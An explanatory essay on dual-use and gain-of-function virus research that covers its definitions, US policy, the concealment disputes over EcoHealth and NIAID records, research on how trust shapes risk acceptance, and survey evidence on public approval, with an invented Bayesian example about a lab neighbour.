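# Public Trust and Research Risk After a Concealed or Disputed Research Program

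## What is dual-use research, and who bears its risk?

Dual-use research is research meant to do good whose results, materials or accidents could also do serious harm. Loosely defined, it includes much of biology, since knowing how a disease spreads can help people stop it or spread it. Public debate has mostly concerned a much smaller set of experiments on viruses, and the usual example is two influenza studies published in 2012.

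Both dealt with H5N1, a bird flu that has infected only about a thousand people in two decades but kills around half of them. Two international teams altered the virus and found that the altered versions could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate*, a magazine history of the dispute in The New Atlantis, says these were the first results to show that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID) funded the experiments. NIAID is part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) describes as the world's largest public funder of biomedical research.

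Defenders thought the knowledge would help health agencies recognize a dangerous strain in the wild and prepare vaccines before it spread. Critics feared that the altered virus might escape, or that the published methods would help somebody build a weapon. The question went to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert panel that the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) set up in 2004 to advise the government on such dangers. The board first recommended leaving out the details another laboratory would need to repeat the work. Then it reversed itself, and both papers appeared with revisions.

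### What the terms cover

Dual-use research of concern (DURC) is the subset of dual-use life-science research judged risky enough to need special review. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024), since replaced, defined it in detail. A study counted as DURC if experts could reasonably anticipate that it would yield knowledge, products or technology that someone could misapply, with little or no modification, to pose a significant threat to public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. An outcome was "reasonably anticipated" if specialists expected it with a non-trivial likelihood. They did not have to be confident of it, but an outcome they thought technically possible but highly unlikely did not count.

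That wording focuses on misuse, but researchers often use the term more widely. *Public awareness, acceptability and risk perception about infectious diseases dual-use research* (MacIntyre, Adam and colleagues, 2020) lists both deliberate release and laboratory accidents as ways DURC on infectious diseases can cause harm.

The term "gain-of-function research" causes more confusion because it has a broad meaning and a narrow one. Broadly, it means work that gives an organism a new or stronger trait. Biologists do this all the time, and most of it worries nobody. In policy disputes, it means work that could make a pathogen more dangerous to people. According to The New Atlantis, the phrase itself came out of those disputes.

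The two meanings can cause misunderstandings. In 2023 a group of 156 virologists defended gain-of-function research partly by pointing to COVID-19 vaccines that use a modified virus as a carrier. Bahry (2023), a critic, replied in *Rational Discourse on Virology and Pandemics* that the example was a red herring. The carrier virus cannot reproduce, and nobody had ever feared that a vaccine of this kind would start a pandemic. Both sides were right about the vaccine, but they were using "gain-of-function" to mean different things.

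Officials have also redrawn the narrow meaning. In July 2026 the US government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) barred federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which has a two-part definition. The work must seek, achieve or run a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

- making a biological agent more harmful;
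- disrupting immunity to it, or the vaccines against it;
- making it resist treatment or escape detection;
- making it more stable or easier to spread;
- changing which species or tissues it infects;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- recreating an agent that has died out.

The work must also be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge of patients that impairs the health system or heavy trade losses in an important farm commodity.

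The 2024 rules for DURC started from a list of organisms and toxins. The new definition drops the list, so the ban can now cover organisms that nobody thought to include. This also makes it harder for a laboratory to tell whether its work is covered, because it has to judge a consequence instead of looking up a name. The 2017 recreation of an extinct relative of the smallpox virus, for instance, plainly meets the last of the seven outcomes, but whether it meets the second half of the definition is a matter of judgment. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) objected that the definitions are broad and that work done in compliance with the safety rules is now labeled "dangerous".

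### The consent problem

Research risk is the chance that a study harms people, including people who take no part in it. In most medical research, the participants bear most of that risk. In a drug trial, for example, the people the drug might hurt are volunteers who have read about the risks, signed a consent form and can drop out later.

Research on a contagious virus can endanger people who are not its subjects. In experiments like the H5N1 studies, the subjects are ferrets, so the ethics review covers animal welfare. MacIntyre and colleagues point out that animal ethics committees approve most dual-use research of concern (DURC) and do not typically consider harm to humans. But an escaped virus could reach people who were "never consulted nor consented". MacIntyre and colleagues regard this as a distinctive ethical problem for the Declaration of Helsinki, the medical profession's main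 statement of principles for research on people.

The problem is worse across borders, because an experiment in one country can harm people in another who had no idea it was going on. Unlike local citizens, they cannot vote out a government that funds work they dislike. International agreements do little to fill this gap. MacIntyre and colleagues note that neither the World Health Organization's health regulations nor the treaty banning biological weapons addresses the governance of dual-use research of concern. National rules are also limited. The 2026 US ban covers only federal money, and the government acknowledged that stopping all such work by American organizations would take new legislation.

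Consent forms cannot solve this, because a pandemic could reach anyone. Everyone would have to sign, and a single refusal would stop the research. Societies do not require everyone's consent to other shared dangers either. They license drivers, for example, without asking each pedestrian. The disagreement is therefore over what should replace individual consent. Bahry holds that a public facing a risk must have a say in it, through open and inclusive deliberation. By his account, the virologists he was answering wanted scientific experts, not legislation, to settle biosafety policy. The New Atlantis argues that the question was political from the start, because expertise in viruses does not qualify anyone to decide how much danger a country should run.

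Critics of the research sometimes overlook that if an experiment really would help to stop a natural pandemic, forgoing it also exposes people to a danger they never agreed to. Lack of consent therefore cannot settle the matter alone. Much depends on the size of the benefits, about which the two sides disagree widely. Bahry reviewed the successes listed by the 156 virologists and found no case in which an experiment creating or enhancing a potential pandemic pathogen had led to a product approved by US drug regulators. He added that the H5N1 work had not prevented COVID-19. He granted that such experiments have value as basic research, which can bring unforeseen benefits, and asked scientists who defend them on that basis to tell the public so.

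### Trust, candor and acceptance

People who can neither inspect a laboratory nor opt out of its risks have to rely on those who run it. Trust is the willingness to rely on people or institutions whose work one cannot check. Trustworthiness is whether they deserve that reliance, through competence, honesty and concern for others. Local residents may distrust a careful laboratory, or trust a careless one for decades because nobody has looked inside.

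Officials tend to treat reducing research risk and building public trust as the same thing. In 2024, the US government's guiding principles included the idea that effective oversight helps maintain public trust by demonstrating that scientists act responsibly. The summary of the 2026 rules, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, published by ASPR, the HHS office for emergency preparedness, promises that they will "restore public trust". Both statements assume that people will trust research more when they can see better conduct. That may be true, but it is a claim about how people react and needs its own evidence. Tighter rules could make laboratories safer and leave the public as wary as before, while a skillful publicity campaign could make the public less wary without making laboratories safer.

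Transparency and candor also differ. Transparency is making information available for others to inspect, whether or not anyone explains it. Candor is volunteering relevant facts, including unwelcome ones, before being forced to. Suppose an institute posts ten thousand pages of laboratory records online, and one page in the middle describes an accident that exposed a worker to a virus. The institute has been transparent, but if its director gives a press conference that week and doesn't mention the accident, she has not been candid. The US Freedom of Information Act supports transparency by letting anyone request federal records, but an agency's release of a document after a two-year fight over a request is not evidence of candor. When Bahry urges scientists to acknowledge their errors, he is asking for candor.

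The last distinction is between how large people think a risk is and risk acceptance, which is whether they are willing to let it go ahead. MacIntyre and colleagues asked about the two separately in a 2017 survey of 552 adults in Australia and the United States. After reading background information, older respondents were less inclined than younger ones to call DURC acceptable, yet they also rated the risk of a laboratory accident lower. The odds of calling DURC acceptable and the odds of giving a higher accident risk rating each fell by about 1 percent with every year of age, or roughly a quarter over thirty years. This is a modest effect in one survey, but it suggests that objections don't come only from overestimating the risk, so correcting the estimate may not remove them. A person can think an accident unlikely and still object, perhaps because nobody asked them or because the people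 in charge seem evasive.

### Four ways to keep the public in the dark

Much of the recent argument about evasiveness involves two more organizations. The Wuhan Institute of Virology is a research center in the Chinese city where doctors first identified COVID-19, and whether it had any part in the start of the pandemic remains unsettled. EcoHealth Alliance is a US nonprofit that held an NIH grant for coronavirus research and passed some of the money to the Wuhan institute. In January 2025, HHS barred EcoHealth from federal funding for five years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Group Involved in Wuhan Virus Studies Debarred by US Health Dept* (2025). The HHS inspector general had already concluded in a 2023 audit that neither NIH nor EcoHealth had effectively monitored the awards. The debarment memorandum released by the House Oversight Committee (2025) includes that audit in its evidence.

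People use "cover-up" for a range of conduct in cases like these, and it helps to separate four things.

A secret program is one the public does not know exists. The United States began a biological weapons program in 1943 and ran it largely out of public view until the 1960s.

An undisclosed fact or interest is something left out of the account of work that people do know about. In February 2020, a group of scientists published a letter in *The Lancet*, a medical journal, that dismissed talk of a laboratory origin for COVID-19 as conspiracy theories. Bahry points out that the letter's organizer funded and worked closely with the Wuhan institute, but readers did not learn this from the letter.

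A false statement or destroyed record damages the evidence outsiders would use to check a research program. David Morens, a former senior adviser at NIAID, pleaded guilty in August 2026 to a conspiracy charge over a plot to conceal federal records about research on the COVID-19 pandemic's origins, according to the Associated Press' *Ex-Fauci adviser pleads guilty to plotting to conceal COVID-19 research records* (2026).

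In a disputed description, the main facts are known but the parties disagree about what to call them. *HHS Formally Debars EcoHealth Alliance, Dr. Peter Daszak* (2025), a press release from the Republican-led House Oversight Committee, describes the Wuhan work as gain-of-function research, while NIH officials maintained that it fell outside the government's regulatory definition.

Concealment and non-disclosure differ in how much they imply about intent. Concealment means knowingly keeping from the public facts that bear on a risk or on the people judging it. A secret program is concealment by design, though a government may have lawful reasons for it. Destroying records to avoid releasing them on request is also concealment, and is much harder to excuse. Leaving out an interest may be concealment, or the person may never have thought the connection mattered. Outsiders usually cannot tell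 which without seeing private correspondence.

A disputed description of research can easily look like a lie even when nobody is hiding anything. Bahry separates whether an experiment is risky gain-of-function work from whether regulators currently recognize it as such under a particular set of rules. An official who answers "no" to the second question may be telling the truth, but a listener thinking of the first hears a denial of something that plainly happened.

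## Why does trust change how much risk people accept?

Most people cannot inspect a laboratory themselves, so their judgment of its risk depends in large part on their opinion of the people in charge. When an official denies something that plainly happened, the denial affects that opinion even though it gives them no new information about the virus.

In *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, the psychologists Eiser and White (2006) think that people's opinion of a hazard, such as a nuclear plant or a vaccine, is partly an opinion of whoever manages it. They compare this to relying on a weather forecast. Someone going for a walk in August can glance at the sky and leave the umbrella at home. In April, when showers come in quickly, she turns on the radio, and her guess about the rain depends on whether she thinks the forecaster knows the subject and will say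 honestly what he expects.

The effect is real but smaller than the theory might suggest. Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, asked 1,070 people (average age 27) to rate 33 hazards ranging from bicycles to nuclear weapons. People rated a hazard as less risky when they had more confidence in the authorities regulating it, but a rise of one standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers spread around the average) in trust went with a fall of only 0.16 standard deviations in perceived risk. The link also varied a good deal between hazards.

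In an influential study from 2000, 90 students relied on trust only for hazards they felt they knew little about. Pauer and colleagues tried to repeat that result and could not. They found that the link with trust was slightly stronger among people who felt well informed. In an analysis they had not fully planned in advance, it was also slightly stronger among people who felt they lacked control over the hazard. The difference was small, so it would be wrong to build much on it, but people living near a virus laboratory lack that control, however much biology they know.

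### Easier to lose than to gain

The best-known claim in this field is that trust is easier to lose than to gain. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993), the psychologist Paul Slovic used this claim to explain why arguments over risk had become so bitter. He saw the conflict as a side effect of participatory democracy, made worse by social and technological changes that systematically destroy trust, rather than as a result of public ignorance or irrationality.

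Slovic's evidence came from a study that gave people 45 statements about the management of a nuclear power plant and asked how each would change their trust. Some statements were good news, such as careful record keeping, and others were the bad equivalent. Slovic reported only how many people chose the most extreme answers. Eiser and White later reanalyzed all the answers, on a scale from −7 to +7, and found that bad news lowered trust by 4.73 points on average, while good news raised it by 3.07.

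Among the individual items, falsified records, a covered-up problem and an official who lied to the government were some of the most damaging to trust. A serious accident that the staff brought under control was among the least damaging pieces of bad news. Finding no evidence that the plant had withheld information was among the good news that raised trust least, so people punished concealment heavily but gave little credit for its absence. The item that raised trust most was a local board with the authority to close the plant.

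Slovic thought trust is easier to lose than to gain partly because bad events are easier to see. A lie or an accident happens on a particular day and can be described. Safety mostly consists of nothing happening, and he asked how many positive events a single day of safe operation should count as. Laboratories have the same difficulty, because nobody announces that a day has passed without a virus escaping.

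In *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004) surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified (GM) food and also found that negative events affected trust more than positive ones did.

But bad news does not always affect trust more than good news. Eiser and White doubted that people stop trusting an institution after one failure, because trust would then have disappeared long ago. In one study they described the same 12 events, half good and half bad, as happening in either the nuclear industry or the pharmaceutical industry, which people viewed less negatively. The bad news had more effect in the nuclear version, and the good news had more effect in the pharmaceutical version. In experiments on food additives, bad news likewise had more effect for colorings, if people already disliked them, while good news tended to have more effect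 for vitamins. Slovic's choice of a nuclear plant therefore probably explains part of his result.

The effect of news on trust also depends on whether it concerns a single event or a standing policy. Eiser and White sorted Slovic's statements into these two groups, with careful selection and training of staff counted as a policy. Good policies raised trust by 3.64 points, compared with 2.50 for good events. Bad events lowered trust by 5.10 points, compared with 4.35 for bad policies. In a second study, designed to test this distinction, good policies had about twice the effect of good events and about as large an effect as bad policies. So the claim that trust is easier to lose than to gain holds best for single events and is weakest for standing policies.

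Treating lost trust as damage in itself is also a problem, because if a laboratory has been careless, its neighbors are right to trust it less. Bearth and Siegrist (2022), in *The Social Amplification of Risk Framework*, object to the common picture of public trust as a finite resource that events drain. They note that saying the public overreacts assumes that someone knows the right level of worry and deserves to be trusted.

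### Shared values, track records and honesty

Slovic's study treats trust as one quantity that rises and falls. Siegrist, Earle and Gutscher (2003), in *Test of a Trust and Confidence Model*, distinguish trust from confidence. Trust rests on the belief that the other party shares one's values, while confidence rests on performance, the belief that things will go as they have before. Either can lead people to cooperate. Siegrist and colleagues tested the idea in a 2002 telephone survey of 1,313 Swiss residents about the risks of electromagnetic fields.

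This sense of "trust" is narrower than the everyday one, but it is useful to separate trust in people's values from confidence in their performance. A resident might be confident in a laboratory that has had no accidents in twenty years and still suspect that its director would put a publication ahead of the neighbors' safety. Another might think the director is decent but unable to keep the laboratory secure. Both elements seem to matter for research. *Building public trust and acceptance towards spray-on RNAi biopesticides* (Rinaldi, Mat Jalaluddin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Swiss study of field experiments with GM crops, in which acceptance depended on shared values about health, the environment and the economy, and on the perceived honesty and competence of scientists and industry.

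Shared values are the harder of the two to define. Palomo-Vélez, Perlaviciute and colleagues (2024) point out in *Are we on the same page?* that researchers do not know what people count as similar values. Until they do, a theory that trust depends on similar values is hard to test.

The division helps explain why a lapse of honesty is worse than a lapse of competence. Capable people sometimes fail, so a single failure is weak evidence of incompetence. But honest people rarely falsify records, while dishonest people tell the truth most of the time because they usually have no reason to lie. One lie is therefore stronger evidence of dishonesty than a hundred true statements are of honesty. Eiser and White cite earlier psychological work in which people needed more examples to conclude that someone was honest than to conclude that someone was dishonest.

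A concealed accident damages trust in two ways. The accident is a failure of performance, and hiding it shows what the staff do when their interests conflict with the public's, which is what people relying on them most need to know.

The Dutch province of Groningen offers some of the best field evidence, because people there live with a risk that others created. Gas extraction has caused more than 1,600 earthquakes, and residents at first faced denials that the earthquakes existed, according to Vojvodic, Busscher and Postmes in *Trust in Science in the Context of Gas Extraction*. Liu, Vrieling and colleagues (2022), in *The role of trust in public acceptability of energy projects*, measured trust in the integrity and competence of those responsible. Both were associated with greater acceptance of the gas extraction, but the link was stronger for integrity, fairly consistently across four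 rounds of measurement. Palomo-Vélez, Perlaviciute and colleagues (2024), in *Trusting the minister or trusting the mayor?*, found a similar pattern for the policy of phasing gas out. Dutch people saw local institutions as more honest and national ones as more skilled, and at both levels integrity explained support for the policy better than competence did.

People who have lived through official denials may care about honesty more than most, so these results may not apply to every hazard. When people judge scientists, competence seems to matter most. For *'Follow the Science'*, Seyd, Hamm and colleagues surveyed 1,501 people in Britain and 1,499 in the United States in February 2022. About half of them chose between pairs of imaginary scientific advisers, who differed in the quality of their work, how much of their data they published, how often they admitted that the evidence had gone against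 them, and five other ways. Competence was central to whom people trusted, but several other things also mattered, including how the advisers related to ordinary people. That survey asked whom to believe about COVID-19, though, while a Groningen household is deciding whether to put up with cracks in its walls, and the motives of the people who profit from the gas are bound to matter more there.

Trust may also depend less on judging a danger correctly than on erring on the side of caution. In another of their experiments on nuclear plants, Eiser and White described managers who judged a situation to be dangerous or safe. Trust changed by about the same amount whether the managers turned out to be right (−0.19) or wrong (−0.39). It rose slightly when they had judged the situation dangerous and fell when they had judged it safe, and it fell furthest when they had missed a real danger and covered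 that up. In a follow-up, one doctor's mistaken reassurance also lowered people's trust in doctors in general. If virologists are like doctors in this respect, a careful laboratory can lose trust because of something that happened at another one.

### Does acceptance come first?

Most of the evidence would look the same if people first decided how much risk to accept from an institution and then formed a view of it. The discussion so far has assumed that they form the view first.

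In a typical survey, *Gene-Edited Food Adoption Intentions and Institutional Trust in the US*, Lindberg (2023) polled 2,000 American adults and found that the 29 percent who were likely to adopt gene-edited food had high trust in government food regulators and the biotech industry. Trust may have made them willing to eat it, or they may have already liked the idea of gene-edited food and so thought well of the people who make and regulate it. A survey taken once cannot distinguish these explanations. Siegrist (2021) reviewed the literature in *Trust and Risk Perception* and concluded that most of it has this weakness. His conclusion carries some weight because he is one of the main defenders of the importance of trust.

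Poortinga and Pidgeon (2005), in *Trust in risk regulation*, compared two models using three sets of British data about GM food. In the "causal chain" model, trust affects how risky people think a technology is, which affects whether they accept it. In the "associationist" model, people generally like or dislike the technology, and their answers about its risks, benefits and regulators all reflect that feeling. The associationist model fitted the data better. On this reading, people's answers about whether they trust the regulators of GM food mostly reflect whether they like GM food.

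The pharmaceutical industry, for example, could gain trust from good news more easily than the nuclear industry because people were readier to believe good things about it. By chance, Eiser had surveyed people's views on nuclear power shortly before the 1986 Chernobyl accident, and he and his colleagues surveyed the same people again afterwards. Opposition grew only modestly, and people's earlier views still strongly predicted their later ones. In two surveys reported in *New Information and Social Trust*, Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues (2002) found that people's response to news about the nuclear industry or the food supply depended on how much they already trusted the industry, as well as on whether the news was good or bad.

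Some evidence suggests that trust influences later acceptance of risk. Palomo-Vélez, Contzen and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in institutions and public acceptability of risky energy production*, followed opinion in the Netherlands over time and tested whether trust at one point affected acceptance of gas extraction later. It did so for one of the two institutions studied, in two of five rounds, which is partial support at best. Both trust and acceptance stayed fairly stable, which makes the effect hard to test because there is little change to explain.

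A large shock produces more change. Visschers and Siegrist (2013), in *How a Nuclear Power Plant Accident Influences Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, surveyed 790 people in Switzerland five months before the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan and again directly after it. *Risk Perception of Nuclear Energy After Fukushima*, a later study of Swiss opinion by Bearth and Siegrist, reports that both times trust strongly affected the perceived risks and benefits of nuclear power, and through them its acceptance. Trust was only part of the explanation, however. Bearth and Siegrist note that acceptance fell more because nuclear power seemed less beneficial than because it seemed more dangerous, as politicians in several countries were promising clean and cheap replacements.

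To tell whether trust drives acceptance or acceptance drives trust, researchers would need to change each one separately. They could tell a random half of their participants that the managers of a virus laboratory falsified their travel expenses, which has no bearing on how dangerous the virus is or how useful the research might be. News of a hidden accident would not work, because an accident is evidence about the risk itself. If trust drives acceptance, the people who read about the expenses should become less willing to let the research go ahead, including those who favored it. If acceptance drives trust, they should think less of the managers but want the same policy as before. A second experiment would give people new evidence that the research produces vaccines and then ask whether the managers are honest. If they rate the managers as more honest, liking the research has increased their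 trust, because they learned nothing new about the managers.

Trust could easily affect acceptance and acceptance could also affect trust, and the balance between the two matters in practice. If acceptance mostly comes first, concealment will drive away few of a research program's supporters, and candor will win over few of its opponents. The program would mainly gain or lose people with no settled view. They could be a large share of the public on a subject as obscure as virus experiments, but they are a much smaller share on GM food or nuclear power.

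### A worked example

An invented case shows how a single omission can change someone's mind about a risk. Its numbers are made up and are not estimates for real laboratories.

A woman lives near a laboratory that studies dangerous viruses. She thinks that 10% of laboratories hide their problems and that the other 90% are candid. Candid laboratories put the chance of a release at 1 in 100,000 per year, and she believes them. For laboratories that hide things, she fears 1 in 1,000. She doesn't know which kind she lives next to, so she takes the average, weighted by how likely each kind is:

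10% × 1/1,000 + 90% × 1/100,000 ≈ 1/9,200

She accepts any risk below 1 in 5,000, so she does not object to the laboratory. More than 90 percent of the risk she estimates comes from the possibility that its staff are hiding something. If the candid laboratories were twice as safe, her estimate would improve only to about 1 in 9,600.

Then she learns that the laboratory left a relevant fact out of a public report. How much this should worry her depends on how often each kind of laboratory does this. Suppose outsiders catch 50% of hiders in an omission, and 5% of candid laboratories leave something out innocently. Out of 1,000 laboratories, 100 are hiders, and 50 of those get caught. The other 900 are candid, and 45 of those make an innocent omission. So 50 of the 95 laboratories with an omission, or 53%, are hiders. (This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence.)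 Her estimate of the risk rises to about 1 in 1,900, and she now wants the laboratory closed, even though the virus, the building and the safety equipment have not changed.

Now suppose candid laboratories make innocent omissions 25% of the time. Then 225 candid laboratories have an omission, along with the 50 hiders, so the chance that hers is a hider is only 18%. Her estimate of the risk is about 1 in 5,300, and she still accepts the research. She would reject it if the rate of innocent omissions were below about 23%.

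In practice, people rarely know how often well-run laboratories make innocent omissions, so their feelings about the research influence their guess, as the associationist reading suggests. Someone who likes the research will tend to assume that busy scientists often forget things, while someone who dislikes it will assume that a candid laboratory would never have left that out. Both can reason perfectly from the same news and reach opposite conclusions. Counting how often well-run laboratories make such omissions would do more to settle their disagreement than learning more about the disputed one.

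If innocent omissions are rare and the woman has turned against the laboratory, there are two ways to win her back. One is to restore her belief in its candor, which has dropped to 47% and would have to reach about 81%. Suppose outsiders keep checking the laboratory's reports on the same terms and find nothing. Half of all hiders would also pass each check, so a clean result is only about twice as likely from a candid laboratory as from a hider, whereas the omission was ten times as likely from a hider. Her belief would therefore pass 81% only after three clean checks in a row. This is Slovic's asymmetry, and it arises here without any bias on her part, because the bad news was stronger evidence than the good news. If innocent omissions were common, the asymmetry would almost vanish.

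She could also come to accept the research again without changing her opinion of the staff. If inspectors can limit what a dishonest laboratory gets away with, the risk she fears from staff who hide things might fall from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 2,700. She would then accept the research while still thinking it more likely than not that the staff hide things. *When does competence matter* (Zheng et al., 2023) suggests that people reason somewhat like this, and that assurance from the situation may substitute for good character when they decide whether someone's competence is of any use to them. Whether stronger oversight reassures people after a breach is a separate question.

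This example keeps her limit fixed at 1 in 5,000. A real neighbor who resents being deceived might lower her limit, and then she might still not consent even if inspections brought her estimate back to 1 in 9,200.

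## Does the public accept this research once it is explained?

The woman in that example knew that a laboratory was nearby, but most people have never heard of dual-use research of concern (DURC). A pollster who wants their opinion has to describe it first, and the description can influence their answers.

MacIntyre and colleagues, whose 2017 survey produced the findings on age mentioned earlier, measured opinion before and after people read about the research. They knew of no earlier study of the general public. The closest study they found surveyed 933 medical students in Pakistan, almost 60% of whom had never heard of DURC.

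### Opinion before and after reading

A survey company randomly selected people from an online panel of 400,000, within quotas for age and sex. Excluding 52 people who worked in medical research, infectious disease research or law enforcement left 274 respondents in Australia and 278 in the United States. They answered questions about DURC, read factual background and case studies in stages, then answered the same questions again. The questions also covered how safely laboratories store dangerous pathogens, whether staff might misuse them, and amateur "do-it-yourself" biology.

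Before the reading, 77% of participants had not heard of dual-use research of concern (DURC), and 36% thought its possible benefits outweighed its risks. Asked whether engineering influenza viruses was acceptable, 36% said yes, 28% said no and 36% were unsure. After the reading, opinion moved against the research on every measure.

| Respondents who said that | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| engineering influenza viruses was unacceptable | 28% | 44% |
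| they were not confident engineered viruses were securely stored | 35% | 52% |
| the risk of a laboratory accident was high or very high | 29% | 42% |
| the risk of bioterrorism was high or very high | 34% | 44% |
| genetically engineered organisms might threaten their health | 49% | 55% |

About two thirds of respondents gave the same answer both times when asked whether the research was acceptable. The published counts imply that of the 185 who changed their answer, 146 moved toward disapproval and 39 toward approval. Of the 198 people who were unsure at first, 92 made up their minds, 73 of them against the research. More than a third of those who first called the research acceptable dropped that answer, compared with 13% of those who first called it unacceptable. The share calling it acceptable fell from 36% to between 26% and 30%.

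Respondents' views on virus storage changed the most, and their views on the threat to their own health the least. Views on storage are opinions about the people looking after the viruses, so the reading seems to have lowered confidence in laboratories more than it made people fear for themselves, although their ratings of accident risk also rose.

Responses to the reading also differed by education. Beforehand, education was not significantly associated with how people rated the risk of accidents or bioterrorism. Afterward, each step up a four-step education scale was associated with roughly half the odds of giving a higher rating for each risk.

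### Was it the explanation that changed their minds?

The survey had no control group of similar people who read about something else and then answered the questions again. Some people change their answers when asked a second time, even if they have learned nothing. That can't fully explain the results, because random changes would go in both directions, and these ran almost four to one against the research. But the procedure itself could have pushed people to change their answers. Someone who says that viruses are securely stored, reads a passage on biosecurity and then sees the same question again may suspect that the researchers expect a different answer.

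*Enhanced threat or therapeutic benefit*, a study of attitudes to human gene editing, randomly assigned Americans either to a control group or to read about particular kinds of edit. Because the assignment was random, any systematic difference between the groups comes from the text.

The choice of case studies matters as much. MacIntyre and colleagues described their material as factual and non-partisan, but acknowledged that the framing could still have introduced bias. A selection of true facts can favor one side. An accident makes a vivid case study, while a prevented pandemic leaves little to describe, which is Slovic's point about safety. The researchers also had views on the subject. They concluded that the benefits of such work remained inconclusive and that policy makers should consider alternatives, and one of them, Dillon Adam, had led a 2017 article that their paper cites among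 those urging caution. None of this makes the material inaccurate, but a virologist who had worked on H5N1 would have written more about recognizing dangerous strains in the wild and might well have got a different result.

Another limitation is that the survey predates the Covid-19 pandemic. The fieldwork took place in 2017, and the paper appeared in the first week of January 2020. Most respondents had never had reason to think about the danger they were judging. People who have since lived through the pandemic may be more afraid of virus research or more supportive of it, and we cannot tell which from the survey.

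### Why most people approved of infecting volunteers

Explaining risky research does not always turn people against it. *Public attitudes to a human challenge study with SARS-CoV-2* (Barker, Collet and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 2,441 UK adults in October 2020. A human challenge study deliberately infects healthy volunteers under close supervision, in this case with the virus that causes COVID-19. The survey found that 78% had not heard of the idea, almost exactly the share who had not heard of DURC. After watching an animation that explained it and answering questions, 69% agreed that "a human challenge study with coronavirus should take place in the UK".

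The researchers asked about approval only after the animation, so nobody knows whether the explanation raised or lowered it. The sample combined 2,137 members of a commercial online panel with 304 people whom the researchers reached through their own networks and social media, and who were probably friendlier to medical research than most. Those 304 had a limited effect on the result, because even if all of them agreed, roughly 65% of the panel must have agreed as well.

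The most obvious difference from DURC is that the people infected would be volunteers. Between 78% and 90% of respondents thought that taking part was the person's own decision, depending on whether they had in mind a friend, a relative or a colleague. Only 33% were willing to be infected themselves.

Neighbors of the medical unit would not have signed consent forms, but they faced little extra risk, because the virus was already spreading across the country and one more leak would have added few cases. By contrast, an escaped flu virus with a new ability to spread between mammals could start an epidemic that would not otherwise have happened. Any comparison of the two surveys has to allow for this difference, because British respondents may have been right that the danger to outsiders was small.

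The benefit was also easy to see, because Britain was entering its second wave and regulators had not yet approved a vaccine. One participant in the focus groups that followed the survey compared the situation to a war, in which people do things they would not normally do. Some of the approval rested on the mistaken belief that challenge studies were a normal part of testing any vaccine.

Purpose also makes a large difference to public approval in other areas. In Pew Research Center's *Most Americans Accept Genetic Engineering of Animals That Benefits Human Health* (2018), 72% of men and 68% of women approved of engineering mosquitoes to limit their breeding and so prevent disease, while 54% of men and 34% of women approved of engineering animals to produce more nutritious meat. Mentioning a benefit may itself raise approval. *Public Support in the U.S. for Human‐Animal Chimera Research*,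 which surveyed people about animals that carry human cells, warns that the survey's introduction mentioned organ transplants and might have nudged people toward approval.

The British questionnaire also named the researchers and a research ethics committee as the people in charge. Of the respondents, 73% trusted them to decide whether the study should go ahead, and 79% trusted the scientists to protect the local community. MacIntyre and colleagues found a hint that oversight matters. Only 4% of Australians and 13% of Americans accepted amateur biology laboratories that regulate themselves, far fewer than accepted engineered influenza viruses. MacIntyre and colleagues suggested that people may trust government regulation more, or may want to restrict such work to official institutions.

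The two surveys can't show that a named committee and a clear benefit are enough to win majority support for virus research, because the surveys also differed in consent, danger to outsiders, country and year. The effect of trust is especially hard to isolate, because acceptance may be what leads to trust. Researchers could separate these influences by describing the same virus experiment to randomly assigned groups, changing one feature for each group.

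People who approve of research in a survey may also not keep that view outside it. *Ethical acceptability of human challenge trials*, which consulted the US public, tried to describe such trials neutrally and warned that its estimates might be "somewhat optimistic" as a result. Outside a survey, people may first hear about a trial from a campaign against it. By the time pollsters began asking about gain-of-function research, there was already a national argument over it.

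### Polls on gain-of-function research since 2021

There are few polls on whether to allow or fund this work, and two from the same month gave very different pictures.

On June 6 and 7, 2021, the US polling company Rasmussen Reports asked likely voters, "Should the U.S. government be funding gain-of-function virus research?" According to its article *Only 40% of Voters Think Dr. Fauci Told the Truth* (2021), 34% said yes, 31% said no and 35% were not sure. The article gives the sample as 1,000 people, but the company's list of the poll's wording, *Questions* (2021), gives 930. The only earlier question asked how closely people had followed the news about federal funding for "so-called" gain-of-function research. Neither question explained the term.

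Three weeks later, a Hill-HarrisX poll of 950 registered voters found twice as much support. Schulte's *Poll*, a short article for The Hill, reports that 67% wanted medical research to keep working with viruses to find cures, even if this might create deadlier mutations. The other 33% wanted this type of research to stop, even if vaccines and cures came more slowly. The article only paraphrases the question.

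Much of the gap probably comes from the missing "not sure" answer in the Hill-HarrisX poll. Among the Rasmussen respondents who took a side, 52% favored funding. If the undecided had split the same way, that would account for a little over half of the difference between 34% and 67%. The rest could come from the mention of cures, from asking whether research should continue instead of whether taxpayers should fund it, or from the different samples. The Hill-HarrisX wording favored continuing, because it tied all the benefits to that choice and presented slower cures as a consequence of stopping. It did mention the danger, though, and most respondents still chose to continue.

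Undecided people seem to move in either direction, depending on how the research is described. In 2017, most of those who made up their minds after reading case studies turned against the research, but people favored it two to one when a question mentioned cures and required them to choose. A program's supporters and critics could therefore each commission a truthful description and report that the informed public agreed with them.

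The June 2021 polls also showed a party divide. Rasmussen Reports found that 52% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans supported funding. In the poll that Schulte reported, 77% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans wanted the research to continue, so the more favorable wording produced a majority in both parties.

Rasmussen also asked whether Anthony Fauci, then director of NIAID, had told the truth about US funding for the research. Among supporters of funding, 69% believed he had, while 84% of opponents believed he had not. Distrust of Fauci may have turned people against the research, but both answers could also reflect party loyalty, since most Democrats believed him and most Republicans did not.

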